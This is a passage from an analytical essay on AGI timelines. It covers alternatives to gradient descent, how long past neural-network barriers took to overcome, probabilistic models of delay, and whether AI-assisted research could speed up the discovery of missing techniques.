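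Sarkar and colleagues used many more copies on a much smaller network, six layers deep and 256 units wide. With 1,048,576 copies, the network reached 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits it needed to encode each byte of new text. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained with backpropagation, did worse, at 3.58, but the evolution strategy took about 180 times as many chip-hours. The researchers also put the transformer at a disadvantage by training it with plain stochastic gradient descent on small batches, while developers normally use more refined versions and far larger batches.

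Chaubard and colleagues reduced the noise by splitting the network. They trained two smaller networks on different parts of the text, each with its own score, so random changes to one did not affect the other's score. Together the two had 8.44 million parameters and reached about 2.5 bits per byte. With the same amount of compute, an undivided network reached 2.9 to 3.0, and it did no better with 1,024 directions per step than with 64. These figures are not comparable with Sarkar and colleagues', which were measured on different text. Splitting reduces the noise, but neither network can build on what the other learns.

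A trillion-parameter model would be about 118,000 times larger than this pair. If the compute needed for an equally accurate step grows with the square of the size, each step would take about 14 billion times as much. Splitting the model into thousands of parts would reduce the compute, but AGI may need knowledge from different fields to interact inside one network. Some researchers are more hopeful, and *Position* (2026) calls this family of methods "underexplored, not underpowered" in its title. They may be right that the methods are underexplored, since populations of a million are very recent.

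For now, the method looks more promising as a supplement. Ma and colleagues kept backpropagation for the gradient and used random trials only to estimate how sharply the error curves, which helps set the step size for each parameter. A model with 770 million parameters reached the same error in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5.

Even an evolution strategy that needed little compute would fail at large parity problems, as gradient descent does, because the copies' average scores depend on the hidden subset only through the same tiny correlation as the gradient. The main advantage of evolution strategies is that they work where no gradient exists. Sarkar and colleagues trained their small network entirely in 8-bit integers, and suggest that evolution strategies could train neural networks together with symbolic modules for memory or calculation. If AGI requires a system of that kind, evolution strategies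 might provide a way to train it.

### Local learning rules and program search

Backpropagation needs an error signal that travels back through the whole network. A local learning rule changes each connection using only information available nearby, which is probably how connections in the brain change.

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 trains each layer on its own objective. The network receives real examples, such as a picture of a 7 with the label "7", and false ones, such as the same picture with the label "4". Training adjusts each layer's connections so that it responds strongly to the real examples and weakly to the false ones. Hinton got an error rate of about 1.4% on handwritten digits, close to what backpropagation achieves with similar networks. But he found the algorithm somewhat slower and did not expect it to replace backpropagation where electricity is plentiful.

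In predictive coding, each layer tries to predict the activity of a neighbouring layer. The units first adjust their activity to minimise the prediction errors, and each connection then changes according to the errors at its two ends. Under certain conditions, these changes closely match those of backpropagation. In a 2024 benchmark, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues found that predictive coding performed as well as backpropagation on small image networks but worse on deeper ones. No developer has announced a leading language model trained with predictive coding.

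Both rules still move parameters down a slope, though each layer or connection computes its own slope. They might make training cheaper on special hardware or allow a model to learn while it runs, but there is little reason to expect them to produce abilities that gradient descent cannot.

Program search departs further from gradient descent, because it looks for computer code instead of parameter values. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program, tests the new versions and builds on the best. Genewein and colleagues list faster methods of matrix multiplication and improved chip circuits among its results. The approach is useful where a computer can score programs quickly. But it still depends on gradient descent, which trained the language model.

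Google's AutoML-Zero project of 2020 searched for learning algorithms without a language model. It randomly changed short programs made of basic mathematical operations and kept those that learned small image tasks best. The search produced a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, so gradient descent evidently works well enough on small problems for this search to select it. It is unknown whether a larger search would find something better, and each candidate would take far more computation to test.

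### New designs that still use gradients

Several well-funded alternatives to language models, including Yann LeCun's world models, still rely on gradient descent. LeCun's design predicts abstract descriptions because a system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to model details that hardly matter, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

According to Transformer, a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version of this design from Meta, learned to move objects it had not seen before on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants such models to predict the effects of actions, so that a system could compare plans before carrying one out. So far this works for fairly short, specific tasks.

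Other companies are betting on systems that learn mainly by trial and error. When these systems use neural networks, they normally learn through gradients too.

If language models turn out to be the problem, these designs could be a fairly easy way around it, because much of the existing hardware, software and expertise would still be useful. They would not help if gradient descent itself were the problem.

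### Repeating evolution

If everything else fails, developers could try to repeat evolution, the process that produced human intelligence. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation this would take in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. She used several biological quantities as "anchors" for the computation that a transformative AI might need. Her evolution anchor covers all the nervous systems that have existed since the first neurons. At a typical moment, they together performed perhaps 10²⁵ operations a second, mostly in tiny creatures such as worms. Over about a billion years, that comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations.

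Her lifetime anchor is based on the number of operations a brain performs while one person grows up. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, explains the calculation. A brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Cotra then multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains. The table compares these figures with the largest published estimate for a single training run, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

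| Basis of the estimate | Operations | Compared with the largest published training run |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 500 times smaller |
| One human lifetime, with Cotra's factor | 10²⁷ | 2 times larger |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times larger |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would need about 24 years to reach 10⁴¹. But much of the growth comes from spending, which has risen 2.5-fold a year and would have to be about three billion times higher by then. If spending stayed the same and only chips improved, at 1.5-fold a year, it would take 81 years. Better algorithms for training neural networks might not shorten this, because they would not necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution.

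A developer might need far less than 10⁴¹. Natural selection did not select specifically for intelligence, and most of the computation in the estimate took place in animals that were not ancestors of humans. A developer who selected directly for intelligence could skip much of that computation.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen agrees that a big enough artificial evolution would eventually work, but he thinks it also needs new ideas and a massive engineering effort. He expects the first attempts to produce basically nothing, because the simulated creatures would not get far beyond the abilities their designers had built in. Designers could simulate physics in more detail or try many different worlds, but both take more computation. A shortcut that saves computation may also remove a path that evolution needed. Adding more computers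 also does not remove the need to finish one generation before starting the next.

His objection is persuasive, because in simulated evolution the choice of environment matters as much as the amount of computation. Evolution therefore gives us reason to think that a failure of gradient descent would not rule out AGI forever, but simulating it is not a realistic way to reach AGI within the next few decades.

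### A cheap algorithm that nobody has found

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already have afforded a training run of that size in 2019, for about $10 million, and none had produced a transformative AI. Byrnes replied that nobody can run an algorithm that nobody has invented. His reply is correct if, as he assumed, the brain's learning algorithm is very different from deep learning.

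He also rejected her factor of 1,000. He thinks it counts the inferiority of human technology twice, because the figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is already an estimate of what a computer needs to simulate a brain. He would put the factor well below 1, because running an algorithm directly takes much less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. For example, a single line of code that computes a sine wave could replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

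In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning algorithm that language models lack and that nobody has discovered yet. His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole design fits into a small genome. Evolution changed it little after the split from chimpanzees, yet humans have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with its own grammar, and he thinks a language model trained on no grammatical text would not invent one.

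Byrnes expects this algorithm, if somebody finds it, to need about 1,000 times less training computation than language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so AGI would take about 2 × 10²², which is 25,000 times less than the largest published training run. Ten H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in a little over three weeks. He admits that his estimate is a guess based on his opinions about how the brain works.

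He also expects the last stage of development to be short. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks this also limits them roughly to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and would look unimpressive for most of that time. Once it could do serious intellectual work at all, he thinks it would need between zero and 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. The whole change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most.

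On this view, the failure of current methods could delay AGI by many years, and AGI could then arrive almost without warning. Changes in language models' scores would be weak evidence of when it will arrive, and a small group without a large data centre might develop it. Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm will come in 5 to 25 years.

### How abrupt would it be?

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, can take a long time to discover. That is a fair answer, but it shows only that such an algorithm might exist undiscovered. His claim about the limits of imitation has also become harder to defend, since language models with reinforcement learning have settled mathematical questions that no human had answered.

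In a long reply to his post, a commenter accepts that a new paradigm is possible but expects it to arrive more gradually. Researchers would probably find a weak and inefficient version of the algorithm first. To get useful results sooner, they would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models or with imitation of human data, even though the brain does not learn that way. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would have trained a system that automates much of AI research on a much larger cluster.

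The reply also points out that an algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of what makes modern language models work, but the ideas in it took many years of research. Byrnes himself guessed in a 2021 post that engineers would need three to six years to build good software and hardware for a brain-like algorithm, compared with about seven for deep learning.

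In the dispute about AlphaZero, the reply puts the gap between a skilled human player and a strongly superhuman one at about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. In Go, each tenfold increase in computation added perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations, so closing the gap took roughly 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, the reply forecasts only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held throughout, closing the same gap would take about 40,000 times more computation.

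Whether this makes progress gradual depends on how efficient the first working version is. If it needs only 2 × 10²² operations to match a skilled human, as Byrnes believes, a large developer already has about 25,000 times that much computing power and could make nearly all of the progress at once. If it is 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, matching a skilled human takes about 10²⁷ operations, twice as many as the largest published training run used. With no computing power to spare, developers would then need better algorithms or more chips to make further progress.

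The first version of a replacement for gradient descent would probably be inefficient, because inventors rarely get a complicated device right at the first attempt. But companies have built enormous data centres for language models, and these would still be there if a new algorithm appeared. The longer it takes to find one, the more computing power will be available to run it.

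## How long would a missing technique delay AGI?

If AGI needs a technique that nobody has yet, the delay depends on how long researchers take to find it. Neural networks have run into barriers of this kind before, and researchers took anywhere from under two years to 24 years to get past them.

### How long past barriers lasted

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that the perceptron, an early neural network, could not learn some simple rules. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights makes it compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold for either input alone to give a 1, and the threshold could not be negative, because two zeros have to give a 0. The sum of the two weights would then exceed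 the threshold too, so the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1.

A hidden layer solves the problem. One hidden unit is active when at least one input is 1, another when both are, and the output is 1 when only the first is active. But researchers lacked a good way to train such units from examples. Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would help, and interest in neural networks declined. Yet *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) lists versions of backpropagation that different researchers produced in 1970, 1974, 1985 and 1986. The core of the technique existed for most of the 17 years before Rumelhart and colleagues made it popular, so much of the delay came from researchers being slow to adopt it.

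Once people could train hidden layers, they met another barrier. According to *Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2015), Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to read ZIP codes in 1989, but training was too slow for them to add more layers, and nobody understood why. Sepp Hochreiter found the reason in his 1991 diploma thesis. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the connection weights and by the slope of the units' activation function. For the S-shaped units used then, that slope is at most 0.25. With weights of about 1, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. Large weights can make the signal explode instead.

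In 1997, Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a remedy for networks that read sequences, called the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. It adds new information to a stored memory, whereas older networks recomputed everything at each step. Each step back through the memory multiplies the error signal by a number that the network can keep close to 1. If that number is 0.99, 37% of the signal remains after 100 steps. Schmidhuber writes in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that LSTM networks solved many problems that no earlier network could learn.

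Very deep networks took longer to become trainable. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists several partial remedies, including training on unlabelled data first and searching for parameters without gradients. In 2015, highway networks applied the LSTM idea across layers instead of time steps. *Solving Nonlinear and High-Dimensional Partial Differential Equations via Deep Learning* (2018) reports that this made networks of up to 100 layers trainable. Later in 2015, residual networks introduced a simpler version in which each layer adds its result to its input, giving the error signal a direct path back. Today's language models still use these connections.

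The most recent delay was much shorter. In late 2024, news reports described disappointing gains from larger pretraining runs, but OpenAI had already released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. If the trouble began soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, as OpenAI's perplexity graph suggests, the remedy arrived about a year and a half later.

| Barrier | Recognised | Remedy | Years |
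|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer perceptrons cannot compute "exclusive or" | 1969 | Hidden layers trained with backpropagation, 1986 | 17 |
| Vanishing gradients in networks that read sequences | 1991 | LSTM, 1997 | 6 |
| Vanishing gradients in very deep networks | 1991 | Highway and residual networks, 2015 | 24 |
| Weak returns to pretraining | 2023–2024 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, 2024 | under 2 |

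For each of these remedies, researchers kept gradient descent and changed the architecture, the objective or the way they computed the slopes. The long waits also date from a time when few people worked on neural networks and computers were slow, so researchers might overcome a similar barrier sooner today.

However, the table includes only barriers that researchers overcame, because only those have an end date. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years but still have no remedy that works well enough for a deployed language model to keep learning. Leaving out such cases makes the typical wait look too short. If vanishing gradients count once, at 24 years, the three solved barriers took about 14 years on average. A standard correction adds the years already spent on unsolved barriers to the total but still divides by the number of solved ones. Including forgetting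 this way raises the average to about 26 years. Histories also rarely mention obstacles that researchers removed within months, which makes the typical wait look too long. With so few cases, neither average is a usable forecast.

### A model with several discoveries in a row

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests modeling the wait for AGI by starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total time needed to make several discoveries in sequence, when the chance of making the next one stays constant over time. A mixture is appropriate because nobody knows how many discoveries AGI needs. He would then stretch the result to allow for changes in the number of people doing original AI research.

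He gives no parameters, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose current methods would produce AGI in exactly 5 years if they are sufficient. If there is a barrier, AGI also needs three new ideas in sequence, each taking 4 years on average, and researchers look for them while companies keep scaling current methods. AGI then arrives in year 5 or with the third idea, whichever is later. The chance that the third idea is still missing after t years is:

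e^(−t/4) × (1 + t/4 + (t/4)²/2)

The three terms in brackets cover the cases in which researchers have found none, one or two of the ideas. At t = 5 the formula gives 87%, so even if the barrier certainly exists, there is a 13% chance that it causes no delay. The formula gives 50% at t = 10.7.

The table also uses the chances of a barrier from the earlier example, which are 18% if the barrier could lie anywhere on the way to AGI and 38% if it probably lies near the end.

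| Assumption | Median years to AGI | 90th percentile | Average delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 18% chance of a barrier | 5 | about 10 | 1.3 |
| 38% chance of a barrier | 5 | about 15 | 2.7 |
| Certain barrier | 10.7 | about 21 | 7.2 |
| Certain barrier, but AI triples the pace of discovery | 5 | about 7 | 0.5 |

The median stays at 5 in the second and third rows because AGI arrives in year 5 in most scenarios. The barrier affects only the late end of the distribution. With a 38% chance of a barrier, there is an 11% chance that AGI takes more than 15 years, which a forecaster who reported only the median would leave out.

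The median is so stable partly because the 5 years in the example are certain. Suppose instead that, without a barrier, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 years. The median without a barrier is still 5 years, but an 18% chance of a barrier raises it to 5.9 years and a 38% chance to 7.0. Real forecasts are at least this uncertain, so a possible barrier should raise their medians somewhat.

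Uncertainty about the number of ideas needed widens the range of possible delays but hardly changes the median. If a barrier is certain to exist and is equally likely to need one, three or six ideas, the median delay is 10.8 years. The chance of no delay rises from 13% to 28%, and the 90th percentile rises from 21 years to 29. Developers may also need time to scale up a new technique after finding it. If that took two years, the median delay for a barrier that is certain to exist would rise by two years, and the 90th percentiles in the second and third rows would rise to about 12 and 17 years.

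### Must the ideas come one after another?

If three groups could look for the three ideas at the same time, the median delay for a certain barrier would fall from 10.7 years to 6.3. Some past discoveries had to come in order. For example, nobody could study vanishing gradients in deep networks until backpropagation made such networks worth training. But the 2017 transformer combined two ideas that could be developed independently, attention, introduced for machine translation in 2014, and residual connections, introduced in 2015.

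Benson-Tilsen expects many of the missing insights to come in sequence. If he is right, hiring more researchers helps less than one might expect, because people can't start on one of these insights until somebody has had the one before it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues for a short wait without counting ideas. In an interview that Benson-Tilsen quotes, he notes that developers are increasing the computing power for machine learning about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history. They are therefore moving quickly through the amounts that AGI might need, which makes the chance of reaching AGI in any one year unusually high.

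As an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it has recently, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and the chance of AGI is about 6% a year. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only because chips improved, by a factor of 1.5 a year, a tenfold increase would take nearly six years and the chance would drop below 2% a year.

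Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic only if developers are increasing every input that AGI needs. He thinks one of those inputs is original thought about the nature of intelligence, which has grown much less than computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But Benson-Tilsen objects that many new researchers think alike and spend their time scaling and varying existing ideas. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger if current methods are sufficient than if an idea is missing. Even if one is missing, extra computing power helps somewhat, because it lets researchers test more ideas.

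### Would investment survive a plateau?

The growth in computing power depends on investors. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski says that investment in computing clusters may have trouble growing at its recent rate after 2028, and cannot do so beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens. If investors lost confidence, companies would have to fund themselves with the income from their existing products. Demski therefore expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. He adds that its failure to arrive by that date would be evidence against deep learning as the right approach.

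Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect a collapse, because language models should already be able to earn a lot of money. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment still pays for most of the companies' spending. Local opposition also threatens growth, and stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

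In the example where a barrier is certain, the median wait rises from 10.7 years to 16.4 if a plateau in year 5 drives away enough money and people to halve the pace of discovery from then on. Interest cooled after 1969, which shows that such a loss can happen.

A plateau could also speed up the search for new ideas. Benson-Tilsen thinks the success of language models is distracting people from other approaches, and if that success ended, some of them would turn to those approaches. Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like algorithm that needs little compute to replace language models, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that progress toward AGI depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find. Such work needs little money, so it could continue through a slump that stopped companies from building data centres. A plateau would therefore delay AGI most if the missing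 technique worked only at great scale.

### Could AI find the missing ideas?

An AI system doesn't have to be AGI to help with AI research. Demski notes that the leading companies are focusing on programming and autonomous systems, partly to automate their own researchers' work. Once AI does the laborious part, people have more time to think creatively and can test ideas sooner. He therefore expects changes as large as human feedback or reasoning training to come more and more often.

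Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the research, but he doubts that it will more than double the pace. He thinks the ideas that matter need deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle with it, and that most researchers never have such an idea. Ten times as much spare time would not produce ten times as many of them. He also thinks the leading companies aren't working on such ideas, so making those companies three times faster would hardly bring AGI closer.

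Demski replies that fields differ in this respect. A programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster with a few small improvements, and AI developers can quickly test whether a change works. He doubts that progress in AI needs deep, once-in-a-century insights.

Doubling the pace would remove most of the delay in the example, lowering the median for a certain barrier from 10.7 years to 5.3. But the amount of work remaining matters as much as the pace. If the missing ideas would take people 50 years to find, doubling the pace would still leave a wait of 25 years.

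The delay also depends on how much of the work AI speeds up, and when. If AI makes half of the work three times faster and doesn't affect the other half, the overall pace rises by only 50% and the median is 7.1 years. If AI triples the pace of all the work, but only from year 3, the median is 5.6 years.

Byrnes expects language models to help find the next approach only as tools, like search engines and programming libraries, and thinks they will never become researchers in their own right. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that prediction, but somebody looking for a new learning method also has to work out which questions to ask.

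### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Cunningham and colleagues collect them, and all are rising, but most measure effort or opinion rather than results.

Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People judge their own speed poorly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had helped.

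The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, especially if a model writes long-winded code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company finds the models worth running, but the share was probably tiny at first.

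The most relevant figure for new ideas is from a comparison of research decisions made by Claude and by Anthropic's own researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing well among possible next steps is part of good research, but it is much easier than seeing that a whole approach is wrong and inventing another.

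METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is better evidence of a speed-up than any of the evidence above, because it concerns results. But the estimate covers well-defined tasks, so it doesn't show that the search for a missing technique has also sped up.

### When would AI progress sustain itself?

Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors, most of them economists, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Progress becomes self-sustaining in this sense if each gain in ability leads, by way of this loop, to a further gain that is larger than the first. The condition is:

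return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in inputs has accompanied a 1% increase in efficiency, and the factor is 1. For the third factor, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that one point corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 15%. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% to produce the next one.

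To estimate the actual effect, they take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assume that AI gave no help in February 2025. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. On these figures, one extra point leads to another 0.56 points, those lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI's help with research therefore amplifies progress from other sources, but progress would slow down without them.

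The calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, and small changes can reverse the result. If efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year, as one estimate they cite suggests, the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Rapid growth in the use of AI for research raises the threshold, because companies are then putting more into research for the same gain in efficiency. The staff's estimate is also probably too high, and a gain in human productivity raises total research output by a smaller percentage, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

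The recent gain may also be higher than the 9% average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain is 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

For a missing technique, their distinction between narrow and broad progress matters more. AI agents may become very good at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing training code faster, but remain poor at finding the kind of breakthrough that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. The loop could then accelerate and still leave the barrier in place. It might also run out of easy gains. Suppose two parts of training each take half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training then needs 50.5% of the original computing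 power, so it becomes about twice as efficient, and further work on the same part achieves almost nothing.

They also describe how a system used only to raise benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps learning after release, which would remove two of the suspected barriers at once. This is most likely if a small experiment can show that the algorithm works. If the benefits appear only in large models, or after months of use, even very fast AI researchers would have to wait for computing power and results.

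Outside forecasters thought a speed-up as large as the threefold one in the example was unlikely. In METR's August 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These forecasts came before most of the evidence from 2026, so they may be too low. But effective compute also includes computing power, so it can grow faster without anyone finding a new learning method.

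### Published estimates

Few people have published a separate estimate of how long it would take to find a new approach. Most forecasts give a date for AGI that combines the chance that current methods are sufficient with the wait if they are not.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2025 | Arrival of the approach that replaces language models | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI that reshapes the world through its own discoveries | 3–10% within 10 to 15 years, another 40–45% in the 45 years after that |
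| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026 | AGI, under various definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without help | 60% by the end of 2028 |

Byrnes defends both ends of his range. He argues that 5 years could be enough because large language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and developers had to build huge data centres and train many specialists in that time. The next approach could use what they built. He argues that it could also take 25 years because people can be slow to find simple ideas. Besides wheels on suitcases, he gives the example of inferring causes from data, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.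 He says he doesn't know when the new approach will come.

Byrnes's range is close to the one in the example with three ideas. In that example, there is an 80% chance that the third idea arrives after 4.4 to 21 years, and raising the average wait per idea from 4 years to 4.6 changes the range to 5 to 25 years. Byrnes doesn't attach a probability to his range, so the match doesn't confirm either estimate, but it does mean the example's invented numbers aren't extreme.

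The survey median is hard to interpret because it moved so much. Sarma and colleagues note that it was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. The experts are unlikely to have learned that much about missing techniques in a year. More likely, ChatGPT's success changed their minds about how far existing methods could go.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about how the yearly chance of AGI will change. Benson-Tilsen puts it at no more than about 1% until the mid-2030s and roughly 1% for decades after that. Demski expects a high chance for a few years, followed by a steep fall if current methods and investment both give out. A forecaster who gives weight to both views gets a distribution with a peak in the next few years and a long, low stretch much later. The median can then fall between the two, in years when AGI is fairly unlikely to arrive.
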